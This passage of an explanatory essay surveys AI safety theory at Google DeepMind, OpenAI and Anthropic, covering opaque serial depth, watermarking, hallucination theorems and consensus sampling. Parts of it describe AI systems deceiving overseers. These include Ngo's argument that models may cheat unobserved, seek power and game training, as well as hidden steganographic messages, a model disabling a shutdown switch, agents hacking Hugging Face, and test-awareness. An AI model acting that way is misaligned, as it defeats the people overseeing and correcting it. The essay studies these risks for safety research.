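The analyst then marks the points in the computation that people can read, such as tokens. For each readable point u, a function fᵤ computes it from the readable points before it. The opaque serial depth is the largest Depth(fᵤ), which is roughly the longest run of consecutive steps between one readable point and the next.

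Work that can happen in parallel adds little to a circuit's depth. To add eight numbers, a circuit adds four pairs at once, then two pairs, then the last pair, for a depth of 3. Adding n numbers this way takes a depth of log₂ n, rounded up. Nobody has a practical way to find the shallowest circuit for a large network, but any correct circuit gives an upper bound on the minimum depth, and all the published values are upper bounds.

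### Counting the steps in Gemma 3 1B

Gemma 3 1B is a small open transformer with 26 layers, which represents each token by 1,152 numbers. In 22 of those layers, a token can draw on at most 512 tokens. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count the longest path through one such layer as follows:

| Operation | Depth |
|---|---|
| Rescale the numbers, four times (a sum over 1,152 numbers and six other steps each time) | 4 × (11 + 6) = 68 |
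| Compute what each token looks for and what it offers | 1 + 11 = 12 |
| Rescale the results and add information about position | 14 + 2 + 1 = 17 |
| Compare tokens (a sum over 256 numbers) | 1 + 8 = 9 |
| Turn the comparisons into weights and average over 512 tokens | (2 + 9) + (1 + 9) = 21 |
| Combine the results | 1 + 11 = 12 |
| Pass each token through a small feed-forward network | (1 + 11) + 2 + (1 + 13) = 28 |
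| Add the results to the running values, twice | 2 |
| **Total** | **169** |

In the other four layers, a token can draw on the whole context, up to 32,768 tokens. That is 64 times as many, which adds 6 to each of two sums, so these layers have a depth of 181. Reading the input token and scoring the possible output tokens cost another 48. The total is

22 × 169 + 4 × 181 + 48 = 4,490.

Writing a longer chain of thought doesn't raise the model's opaque serial depth, because every token ends one path and starts another. If the same model instead passed itself unreadable lists of numbers for 1,000 steps, its depth would be about 4.5 million.

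### Values for other models and designs

A calculation by hand can take hours, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also released a program that does it in seconds from a model's code. It needs no trained model, and its bounds for Gemma 3 are about 28% higher than those they found by hand. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, used the program on newer Google models:

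| Model | Upper bound | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,490 | By hand |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,206 | By hand |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,754 | By hand |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,662 | By hand |
| Gemma 4 31B | 13,750 | Program |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 21,235 | Program |
| DiffusionGemma, if people can read its intermediate states | 23,571 | Program |
| DiffusionGemma, if they can't | 608,016 | Program |

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggested that mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, are probably shallower than ordinary models, because the one they tested had a bound on depth of only 4,096. But that model had 28 layers and the Gemma model they compared it with had 48, which may explain much of the difference. Among the Gemma 4 models, the mixture-of-experts model, Gemma 4 26B A4B, has the higher bound.

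DiffusionGemma shows how much a model's depth can depend on what people can read. It starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block up to 48 times, rather than writing one token after another. Each revision passes both tokens and lists of numbers to the next. The model's depth is 28.6 times that of the Gemma 4 model it came from if those numbers are unreadable, but 1.1 times if they are readable.

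To find out which figure was fairer, Engels and colleagues replaced the numbers at each position with a few likely tokens. Keeping only the eight most likely tokens, or only those with a probability above 3%, did not hurt performance on tests of mathematics, science and programming. The tokens above 3% were mostly guesses at the final text or something close to it. Many of the top eight made no obvious sense, because the model often gave most of the probability to its first choice and the other seven were arbitrary. Engels and colleagues conclude that DiffusionGemma is about as transparent as Gemma 4, but they call the argument "not airtight" and warn that different training could make later models less readable.

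How depth grows depends on the model's design. In a transformer with L layers, T tokens and D numbers per token, depth grows in proportion to L(log T + log D), so longer texts add little. In a recurrent network, which passes an unreadable state from each token to the next, depth can grow as (L + T) log D, so doubling the length of a long text can roughly double the depth. If a model keeps unreadable memories between conversations, its depth has no bound in terms of L, T and D.

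### Why the question became urgent

In December 2025, Shah told Wiblin that his median estimate was that chain-of-thought monitoring would remain useful for another four or five years. Many people in the field feared it would last only one or two. In July 2026, Farquhar and Shah said the team would increasingly prepare for models whose chain of thought is no longer informative.

The issue arose in practice that September with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) report in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* that Astra's chain of thought is substantially less informative to monitors than those of earlier OpenAI models. The cause is unclear, but some reports suggested that Astra is a looped transformer, which runs its layers several times before writing each token. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the computation depth of the company's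 frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because Sheffield and colleagues, most of them at the nonprofit Redwood Research, estimate that ordinary scaling doubles depth only every three or four years, and they think Astra could be two or three times as deep as its immediate predecessors.

Sheffield and colleagues want companies to report depth publicly, so they have proposed a stricter rule for what counts as readable. Under this rule, a model's tokens are readable only if the model learned their meanings by imitating material that people understand, and if developers haven't added new kinds of output or trained the model to use tokens as a code for something else. When a model passes on a blend of several possible tokens instead of choosing one, Brown-Cohen and colleagues would treat the blend as readable, but Sheffield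 and colleagues wouldn't. For a model that takes 1,000 such steps, this difference changes the depth score about a thousandfold.

The depth figures also depend on the rules for circuits. Sheffield and colleagues allow any operation on two 32-bit numbers and look harder for shortcuts, which lowers Gemma 3 1B's depth from 4,490 to 1,954. Because a company could report a reassuring figure just by counting differently, Sheffield and colleagues recommend reporting a secret design's depth as a multiple of a public model's.

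Even with agreed rules, depth measures how many consecutive steps a model could take unseen, not how much thinking it does in those steps. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores high mainly because it repeatedly rescales sets of 16 numbers. These calculations add 12,200 to its score but involve no learned parameters, and Sheffield and colleagues regard this result as a flaw in their definition. A low score doesn't guarantee that a model's written reasoning is legible or honest, and readable snapshots may not reveal how the model got from one to the next.

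### Theory surviving or theory redirected

Some of the people who worked on the older theory also worked on the new paper. Brown-Cohen had proved theorems about debate, and Lindner and Shah had both worked on MONA. But the new paper is much less ambitious mathematically than the debate papers. It consists of a definition of depth, rules for calculating it and short arguments about how it grows. Its hardest question, what people can read, remains a matter of judgement.

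Brown-Cohen and colleagues published the measure in March 2026, and by June other researchers at Google DeepMind had applied it to DiffusionGemma, which Google had just released. Engels and colleagues credit Shah, who leads the team, with the idea. In the hiring post, Farquhar and Shah present the measure as technical support for governance, which may need standards that are easy to understand, apply to every company and are hard to game. Nobody has reported that Google changed or rejected a design because of its score.

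The measure is therefore better evidence that theory was redirected to near-term questions than that a slow agenda survived. It shows that a theorist's skills can be useful to a team that has turned towards production, at least when the question concerns the next generation of models. It can't show that the company would wait years for an answer. The causal and debate work is better evidence of that, and the team hasn't ended either. Farquhar and Shah expect a growing share of the team's effort to go into applying research, mainly through Deep Alignment and through monitoring and restricting models that might be misaligned. They also plan to keep investing in amplified oversight, because they know of no approach except alignment that might still work for very powerful systems.

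## OpenAI's work by theoretical computer scientists and conceptual researchers

In 2022, four years after it published the first debate proposal, OpenAI recruited the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson to work on similar questions. He had spent most of his career studying the capabilities and limits of quantum computers. OpenAI's alignment team asked him whether theorems about weak verifiers and powerful provers could help people get the truth out of a much more capable AI system. Aaronson took leave from the University of Texas at Austin and worked mostly from home, and within five months his main project was on a different topic.

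In his November 2022 talk *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, Aaronson explained how he chose his projects. He wanted problems that raised a real safety worry, that theoretical computer science could help solve, and whose answers OpenAI could deploy in GPT. He had feared that no problem would meet all three conditions. The verifier theorems were an awkward fit because nobody has a mathematically precise definition of "the AI being nice to humans".

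In weekly calls, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, encouraged Aaronson's concrete projects but said he really wanted a mathematical definition of goodness. Aaronson promised to keep thinking about it but found it hard to make progress.

### A watermark in the choice of words

Aaronson's main project was a watermark, a hidden statistical signal that would let OpenAI prove that a text came from GPT. It could help catch plagiarism, mass-produced propaganda and attempts to imitate someone's writing.

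A language model gives each possible next token a probability, and the company's server then draws one at random. Aaronson left the probabilities alone and replaced the random draw with a pseudorandom function. Such a function always returns the same output for the same input, but its outputs look random to anyone without its secret key. For each candidate token i, the function takes that token and the few tokens before it, and returns a number rᵢ between 0 and 1. If the model gives the candidate probability pᵢ, the server chooses the candidate with the largest value of

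rᵢ^(1/pᵢ).

Suppose the model gives "mat" a probability of 0.75 and "rug" a probability of 0.25, and the function returns 0.5 for "mat" and 0.9 for "rug". The values are then 0.5^(4/3), or 0.40, for "mat" and 0.9⁴, or 0.66, for "rug", so the server writes "rug" even though "mat" was more likely. If the function had returned 0.7 for "rug", its value would have been 0.24 and the server would have written "mat".

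In general, "rug" wins if its number is greater than the cube root of the number for "mat". Both numbers look uniformly random to a reader without the key, so the chance that "rug" wins is

∫₀¹ (1 − r^(1/3)) dr = 1 − 3/4 = 1/4.

This is exactly the probability the model gave it, and the same holds for any number of candidates. The guarantee covers each choice separately. If the same few tokens appear again, the same numbers do too, so the choices are correlated.

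Someone with the key can recompute the number for every token in a text. In text a person wrote, these numbers average about 0.5. The server favours tokens with high numbers, so the average would be about 0.63 if every step were a choice like "mat" or "rug". Over 300 tokens, chance alone seldom moves the average by more than 0.03. Aaronson's test adds up a function of the numbers instead of averaging them, but works for the same reason.

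The signal depends on the model having more than one plausible next token, so a list of the first hundred prime numbers can't carry a watermark. If the model gives one token a 99% probability at every step, the average rises only to 0.507, and the detector needs about 300 times as much text. Aaronson proved an upper limit on how many tokens a detector needs, given the average randomness in the model's choices.

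### Why OpenAI kept the watermark unreleased

Hendrik Kirchner, an OpenAI engineer, built a working prototype. It needed only a few hundred tokens to give a reasonable signal, which survived small edits and reordered sentences but not paraphrasing by another AI system. A student could also evade detection by asking for an essay in French and running it through a translation program.

In 2022, Aaronson hoped that future versions of GPT would include the watermark, but OpenAI never deployed it. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, based on a talk he gave in October 2025, he says the company worried, among other things, that customers would hate the idea and leave for a competitor. This account comes from someone who wanted the tool released, but the worry is easy to understand. The only company to watermark its text would risk losing customers, while much of the benefit would go to teachers and others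 who don't pay for the product.

Google DeepMind has since deployed what Aaronson calls an extremely similar method in Gemini, as part of its SynthID system. People have to apply to use the detector, and he complains that Google has been stingy with access.

The project depended on Aaronson, who was visiting on a two-year leave, and an engineer. Aaronson now runs a group on theory and alignment in Austin with a three-year grant from Coefficient Giving. While at OpenAI, he also proposed hiding a cryptographic off switch in a model's weights, where the model could not find it. By 2025 he was warning that a model might be able to disable the switch without finding it, for example by wrapping itself in code that overrides any shutdown. He said that after several years he still had no systematic answer to what theorists could do for alignment.

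### A theorem about hallucination

Adam Tauman Kalai, who works at OpenAI, has proved theorems about hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that language models produce. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) relates hallucinations to the simpler task of recognising whether an answer is valid. Kalai's coauthors Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang were also at OpenAI, and Santosh Vempala was at Georgia Tech.

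Their main theorem is about base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no further training. For each prompt c, let V_c be the set of valid answers and E_c the set of plausible errors. Assume that the training text contains only valid answers. Now make a quiz in which half the items are valid answers from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random. The model takes the quiz by accepting any answer to which it gives a probability above 1/min|E_c|, where min|E_c| is the smallest number of errors for any prompt. If err_quiz is the share of the quiz it gets wrong, and err is the share of errors among the answers it generates, then

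err ≥ 2 × err_quiz − max|V_c| / min|E_c| − δ.

The middle term is small when there are many more wrong answers than right ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to the answers it accepts and their frequency in the training distribution.

Suppose a model has to give the birthday of someone it knows nothing about, and its training text always answers such questions with a date. It spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364, and the model rejects every date because each has a probability of 1/365. It therefore gets all the errors right and all the valid answers wrong, for an err_quiz of 0.5. Since it accepts nothing, δ is zero. "I don't know" also counts as valid, so the theorem gives

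err ≥ 1 − 2/364 ≈ 0.995.

The true error rate is 364/365, or about 0.997.

The proof covers the two ways a model can fail the quiz. If the model accepts an error, it gives that error a probability above the threshold and so generates it at least that often. If the model rejects valid answers that are common in the training text, calibration requires the total probability it gives to all the answers it rejects to be about the same as their total in the training text. Each rejected answer has a probability no higher than the threshold, and there are too few valid answers to make up that total, so most of it goes to errors.

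A model can avoid hallucinating by always answering "I don't know". In the birthday example, its δ would be 1, and the theorem would guarantee nothing. So the result implies that a base model can't both match its training text and avoid errors about facts it had no way to learn, but it doesn't make hallucination inevitable. Kalai and colleagues argue that standard pretraining keeps δ small, because a model with a large δ could improve its training score just by rescaling some of its probabilities.

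They also estimate how many such errors to expect. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, because the share of facts seen once is a good estimate of the share never seen. This extends Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which did not cover prompts or expressions of uncertainty.

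*Innovation* (2026), a later paper on the 2023 framework, points out that the framework has no notion of truth beyond the training distribution. In that framework, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even if the statement is true. The 2025 theorem separates valid answers from errors but assumes that the training text contains no errors. Kalai and colleagues expect real error rates to be higher because models also copy mistakes from their training text.

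### Tests that reward guessing

Companies train base models further, partly to reduce hallucination. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination persists because models are evaluated with tests that give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best answer has a 10% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns 0. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for expressing uncertainty.

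They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points (the paper says 2, but its formula gives 3). A model that is 60% confident would expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points for answering, so it should say it doesn't know. At 80% confidence it would expect 0.2 points and should answer. They want established benchmarks to adopt this rule, because a few extra tests for hallucination would not outweigh all the tests that reward guessing.

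The mathematics is simple, and the paper calls the proof trivial. The argument depends much more on how far developers train their models to do well on public benchmarks. A company could penalise confident errors in its own training regardless of what leaderboards reward, though its models might then rank lower.

### Sampling from models that might be malicious

Kalai's other recent safety paper is about outputs that look harmless but aren't. A model could encode a credit card number in a picture of a horse, and cryptographers have proved that some hidden messages are undetectable from the picture alone. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, propose comparing the probabilities that several models assign to the same output. The model that hid the message assigns its own picture a much higher probability than the others do. Adam Kalai is the only author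 from OpenAI. Yael Tauman Kalai is at MIT and Or Zamir is at Tel Aviv University.

The user supplies k models, a number s of them to treat as safe, and a maximum number of attempts R. The algorithm doesn't need to know which models are safe:

1. Choose a model at random and have it produce an output.
2. Find the probability that each of the k models gives to that output. Accept the output with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest values divided by the average of all k.
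3. After a rejection, try again. After R rejections, abstain.

Suppose there are three models and the user treats two as safe. The models produce an ordinary picture with probabilities of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04, so the algorithm accepts it with probability 0.025/0.03, or 83%. They produce a picture containing a hidden message with probabilities of 0.001, 0.003 and 0.896, so the algorithm accepts it with probability 0.002/0.3, which is less than 1%.

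For any set of unsafe outputs, the theorem guarantees that

P(unsafe output) ≤ R × (average risk of the s safest models).

The proof starts from the chance of drawing a given output in one attempt, which is the average of the probabilities that the k models assign to it. Multiplying this by the chance of accepting the output gives the average of the s smallest probabilities, which can't be more than the average over the s safest models. Making R attempts multiplies the risk by at most R. This bound holds without anyone specifying which outputs are unsafe. If two of three models each have a one-in-a-million risk and R is 10, the combined risk is at most ten in a million, however malicious the third model is.

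The guarantee is worth little if fewer than s models are safe. Kalai and colleagues think it may be more realistic to expect some of several independently developed models to be safe than to certify a particular one, but they admit that this assumption is neither trivial nor inherently justified. The assumption is more plausible for a backdoor planted in one model than for a jailbreak, since some jailbreaks work on many companies' models.

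The algorithm also has to find outputs on which the models agree. The chance that it abstains is

(1 − Z)ᴿ,

where Z is the sum, over all possible outputs, of the average of the s smallest probabilities. If two safe models out of three overlap by 0.2, the algorithm abstains with probability at most 0.9ᴿ. That is 35% for 10 attempts and 0.5% for 50, but the larger number makes the safety guarantee five times weaker. For long texts, even two harmless models may have almost no overlap, because each has its own way of putting things. The algorithm would then nearly always abstain. It is better suited to yes-or-no decisions, chemical formulas and other tightly constrained answers.

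Kalai and colleagues tested the algorithm on 30 image prompts, in what they call a sanity check. One of the three sources hid a 20-digit card number in every picture it produced. The algorithm never returned a picture containing the number. It abstained on 37% of prompts when allowed one attempt and on none when allowed four. But the two ordinary sources were the same open model, Janus-Pro-7B, so they agreed perfectly. The unsafe source was also unusually easy to detect, because it gave its own picture a probability of one.

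*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a version that abstains less often. This version keeps the rejected outputs and, in one variant, randomly decides after the last attempt whether to return one of the better ones or abstain.

Kalai has worked on hallucination and consensus sampling since at least 2023, with different co-authors on each paper. Several OpenAI colleagues co-wrote one of them with him, but the papers seem to reflect his own interests more than a team's research programme.

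### Ngo's argument about deceptive systems

Richard Ngo's project at OpenAI was conceptual. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, which he wrote with Lawrence Chan of Berkeley and Sören Mindermann of Oxford, was an attempt to connect older arguments about dangerous AI to the way companies actually train models. It assumes that a company pretrains a large network and then rewards it according to human feedback. The argument has three steps:

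1. Human feedback rewards behaviour that looks good. A system that understands how people train and check it can behave well where they are looking and cheat elsewhere. Punishing the cheating they catch then favours subtler cheating.
2. The system tends to learn goals that consistently go with reward. These might include convincing people instead of telling them the truth, or acquiring resources, which are useful in many tasks.
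3. If such a goal is broad and long-term, the system has a reason to seek power. It also has a reason to score well in training, because people will then trust it and training will leave its goal alone.

The evidence is strongest for the first step. Researchers had rewarded a simulated claw for grasping a ball, and it learned to hover between the ball and the camera so that it only appeared to grasp it. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann tested GPT-4, which correctly answered 85% of a set of difficult questions about itself. In another test, it correctly judged, for every news article, whether the article could have been in its pretraining data. A system would need abilities like these to tell training from real use, but having them doesn't show that it would exploit the difference.

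The main objection is to the second step. Ngo and his co-authors call it an open question how far existing networks plan towards goals of their own, and say their argument only requires that this become much more common. Good goals are also correlated with reward. InstructGPT was trained to follow instructions in English but also followed them in French, so it may have learned to obey in general. Ngo and his co-authors reply that a system could learn good and bad goals together and find loopholes in the good ones, which shows that the danger is possible but not how likely it is.

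Ngo and his co-authors defend their informal method by arguing that nobody can yet verify how a neural network will behave, and that new abilities can appear with little warning. Ngo had published an informal account in 2020, and neither of his co-authors worked at OpenAI, so the paper seems to develop one researcher's argument. OpenAI describes a different approach in *How we think about safety and alignment*, preferring incremental steps and continuous measurement to "working backward from hypothetical end states".

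### Safety cases for training

In 2026, OpenAI's conceptual writing increasingly came from the company itself, and recent accidents prompted much of it. In July, its agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August, cited that incident and early evidence that Astra might reach the company's Critical threshold for cyberattack capability as reasons to strengthen safeguards throughout training. Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that in September a misconfiguration briefly gave another model limited internet access, and OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models.

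At the end of that month, OpenAI published guidelines for training models by reinforcement learning and described safety cases as an "aspirational north star". As Feakins, Habli and Morgan define them in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), safety cases concern whether a system is safe enough to deploy. OpenAI was applying the idea at an earlier stage, to the training run itself, because its agents had caused trouble before release.

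The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* describes guidelines on alignment, containment and monitoring:

- Developers should remove tasks that reward cheating, and track whether models recognise that they are being tested. Automated graders should not see a model's chain of thought, so that training doesn't teach the model to disguise it.
- Before relying on a sandbox, developers should have partly trained versions of the model try to break out of it.
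- A monitoring system should be able to pause a run automatically, and developers should store records of what agents did where nobody can alter them.

These are mostly engineering practices. A full safety case would also need an argument that together they make serious harm sufficiently unlikely. OpenAI acknowledged that it would be hard to make this argument as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, wasn't sure the measures would be enough, but thought implementing them fully would be a huge improvement.

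OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning on its frontier models on 1 October. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 November, lists safety cases among the company's new processes and describes a safety review that a model needed before it could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. The company said these requirements slowed its releases. This is the clearest reported case of OpenAI changing how it works to accommodate structured safety arguments, although the idea of safety cases came from older industries.

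On 30 November, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI systems may surpass people. They argued that even a system with the right goals could escape human control if its abilities far exceeded what people can understand. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that the proposal builds on an essay by chief scientist Jakub Pachocki from eight days earlier. Under the proposal, developers would have to show that they can reliably monitor a model before crossing the first threshold.

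The thresholds would be based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and better models have lower perplexity. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Pachocki accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more capable by reasoning for longer without crossing a perplexity threshold, which is presumably why OpenAI also wants to use other evaluations.

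## Anthropic's conceptual papers and small mathematical models

Anthropic ranks experiments above theory. *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues that science rarely moves fast without close contact with what it studies, and that there are too many possible AI systems and failures to explore through theory alone. It cites the history of neural networks as an example. For a long time, people assumed on theoretical grounds that a network in training might get stuck at a poor solution, but this turned out not to be the obstacle they expected. Adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a network, came as a surprise.

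Anthropic acknowledged that theoretical and conceptual work had a place and that good experiments often improve it. But it also described its research plans as short-term bets that it would change as it learned more, an approach that would make a slow mathematical agenda hard to sustain.

The nearest thing to a recent restatement is *The Persona Selection Model*, in which the Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) call for theories that predict how AI systems will behave in new situations and how different training would change them. They want experiments to test these theories, which makes the work closer to physics than to pure mathematics. Christopher Olah had already co-written the best-known example of such work.

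### Five features in two dimensions

Researchers often find single neurons in neural networks that respond to several unrelated things. In September 2022, Elhage, Hume and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, offered an explanation in *Toy Models of Superposition*. A feature is a property of the input that the network tracks, such as whether a text is in French. The network represents each feature as a direction in the space of its internal activity. Two dimensions have room for only two directions at right angles, but a network can represent more features than it has dimensions if their directions overlap somewhat. This is called superposition.

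Their model has to squeeze a list of n features into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then recover the list:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Here x is the list of feature values, W gives each feature its direction, h is the compressed version and b is a list of adjustable constants. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises

L = Σ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²,

averaged over many inputs, where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

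Take five features and two dimensions. One solution is to point the five directions at the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart and overlap by 0.31, while the others are 144° apart and overlap by −0.81. For simplicity, suppose that features are equally important and are either off (0) or on (1). Set the squared length of each direction to 1.45 and each constant to −0.45. If only the first feature is on, the outputs are:

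- for the first feature, 1.45 − 0.45 = 1
- for each neighbour, 0.31 × 1.45 − 0.45 = 0
- for the other two, −0.81 × 1.45 − 0.45 = −1.62, which ReLU turns into 0.

The network recovers all five values from two numbers, but it makes errors when several features are on together. If two neighbours are on, each comes out as 1.45. If two features that aren't neighbours are on, both come out as 0 and the feature between them, which is off, comes out as 0.45.

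The pentagon has a lower average error than storing only two features when features are rarely on. If each feature is on 5% of the time, independently of the others, the pentagon's error is about 0.03, compared with 0.14 for a network that stores two features perfectly and outputs the average for the other three. If each feature is on half the time, the same pentagon has an error of 1.5, compared with 0.75 for storing two features.

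Elhage and colleagues found this pattern in trained networks. When every feature was always present, their five-feature network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When features were absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs whose members pointed in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged in a pentagon. A version without ReLU could not erase the overlaps, and it stored only as many features as it had dimensions.

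### From the pentagon to Claude

If a network packs features together like this, a researcher might be able to unpack them with a sparse autoencoder. In its simplest form, the autoencoder takes the network's activity h and computes

f = ReLU(Eh + c) and ĥ = Df + d,

and training minimises the error in ĥ plus a penalty for the total of the values in f:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ.

The autoencoder rebuilds h from a dictionary of directions, the columns of D. Without the penalty, it could use hundreds of directions at once, and the reconstruction would explain nothing.

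*Toy Models of Superposition* mostly reported experiments on networks small enough to train in minutes. Within three months of its publication, researchers at Conjecture, a London start-up, had recovered features from artificial data with a sparse autoencoder. In October 2023, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*, in which they extracted more than 4,000 features from 512 neurons of a one-layer language model. By May 2024, 20 months after *Toy Models of Superposition*, the company had extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a model its customers were using.

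Later results complicated the simple picture, though the pentagon already shows one difficulty. When two features that aren't neighbours are on together, their sum points exactly along the direction of the feature between them. The penalty is lower for one active feature than for two, so an autoencoder with the right dictionary would still report the wrong feature. In 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction can represent. Other researchers found in 2025 that a larger dictionary splits the items of a smaller one into finer parts, so the items aren't basic units. Google DeepMind largely moved on from the method.

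These results are evidence against the idea that one dictionary would list a model's concepts, but they don't affect the basic mathematics of superposition. Anthropic kept using sparse autoencoders, and its safety report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 includes an analysis based on them. Marks and colleagues cite this analysis as evidence about what training changes.

### Using a language model as a predictor

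*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) is not based on a similar chain of experiments. It appeared in February, soon after Evan Hubinger moved to Anthropic from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for theory, so most of the thinking probably predates his move.

Hubinger and colleagues ask whether people could get useful work from a very capable pretrained model while leaving it as a text predictor, which might have no goals of its own. A user would condition the model, which means giving it some text as evidence and having it predict what goes with that text. For example, the user could supply the title page of a paper from a future in which good researchers had spent decades on alignment, and have the model predict the rest of the paper.

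The predicted author might be an AI system. If the model predicts that dangerous AI systems will exist by the date on the title page, it may produce the paper one of them would write, perhaps to mislead the people who use it. An accurate predictor would reproduce the deception even with no intent to deceive.

Asking for better work makes this worse. In an invented example, the model expects misaligned AI systems to write 10% of papers in 2040. It expects 5% of their papers to contain a breakthrough, against 0.05% of papers by people. Given a paper with a breakthrough, the probability that a misaligned system wrote it is

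(0.10 × 0.05) / (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.0005) ≈ 92%.

For an ordinary paper it stays close to 10%. Hubinger and colleagues suggest describing a world where such systems are less likely to exist, for instance because something has halted AI development, and asking only for work that people could plausibly have done. Both limit what a user can get, and the description must also be believable, because the model might rate an elaborate account of a world without AI as more likely to be fiction.

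The proposal has become less workable as a plan because companies now train their best models heavily by reinforcement learning instead of leaving them as predictors. This training rewards text that leads to success, whether or not anyone would have written it. It might still amount to conditioning, with each rewarded answer serving as evidence about what kind of author the model should predict. Marks and colleagues discuss this view, which they call "fine-tuning = conditioning", and find it somewhat too strong.

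Part of their reason is a coin-flip test. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who would pose a probability problem if the coin came up heads and ask for help poisoning a city's water if it came up tails. The model continued the user's text with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Other versions of the test showed the same bias. The underlying pretrained model usually gave each side a probability of about half. Prediction alone would not explain favouring the side that leads to a more agreeable task.

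The worry about predicting other AI systems has held up better, though in another form. New models now learn partly from text by and about AI systems. When Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about hiding its secret goal, the model continued with "making paperclips", the standard goal of rogue AI in stories. They consider it extremely unlikely that Claude's later training rewarded an interest in paperclips.

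No experiment on the central proposal followed soon after. Hubinger's university co-authors did more mathematical work on the related problem of how to reward a predictor whose predictions influence events. Of the three Anthropic works discussed here, this paper depended least on early results, but it is an argument rather than a set of theorems. Hubinger later led experiments at the company, including one on models with hidden harmful behaviour.

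### The assistant as a character

The persona selection model keeps the idea of a predictor and applies it to the assistants that companies actually sell. Marks, Lindsey and Olah claim no originality for it and list *Conditioning Predictive Models* among its forerunners. *The persona selection model* states the hypothesis in four parts:

1. Pretraining teaches a language model to simulate many characters, or personas, including real people, fictional people and AI systems. The model therefore begins with a range of hypotheses about what "the Assistant" in a dialogue is like.
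2. Post-training acts as evidence about that character. Each example makes the hypotheses that predicted it more likely and the others less likely.
3. The result is still a range of characters, and the conversation so far affects which one appears.
4. To predict what an AI assistant will do, ask what this character would do.

An invented calculation shows how one example can change a lot. Suppose the model starts out 99% sure that the Assistant is helpful and 1% sure that it is malicious. A helpful assistant slips a security hole into a program without being asked 0.1% of the time, and a malicious one does so 50% of the time. After one such program, the probability of malice is

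(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 83%.

If the user had asked for insecure code, say for a class on security, both characters would probably have written it. The program would then be no evidence of malice, so the probability of malice would stay at about 1%.

Published experiments match both halves of this. Models trained to write insecure code later expressed a desire to harm people in conversations unrelated to code. The effect went away when researchers changed the training prompts to ask for insecure code. A model trained to use outdated bird names began answering other questions as if it were still the nineteenth century, giving the number of American states as 38.

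Other evidence comes from inside the models. OpenAI researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find a feature that strongly controls this kind of spreading misbehaviour in GPT-4o. The same feature responds to quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary documents. Another group found a direction that separates assistant-like behaviour from other behaviour. This direction is also present in pretrained models, where it seems to represent helpful professionals. Marks and colleagues warn that features carried over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

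Since the experiments came first, the theory's success in explaining them is only moderately impressive. Predictions made afterwards are a better test, and other researchers began making them within weeks:

- *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports in March that emotional content is as easy to detect in the activity of pretrained models as in that of finished ones.
- *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) takes directions for character traits from early in pretraining and finds that they still steer the finished model.
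- *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) asks how much of a finished model's behaviour researchers can understand by questioning the pretrained one. If the hypothesis is right, the answer should be a lot.

The first two fit the claim that later training reuses what is already there, but they can't rule out that it also adds something new, which is the possibility that matters most for safety.

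### What would count against the persona hypothesis

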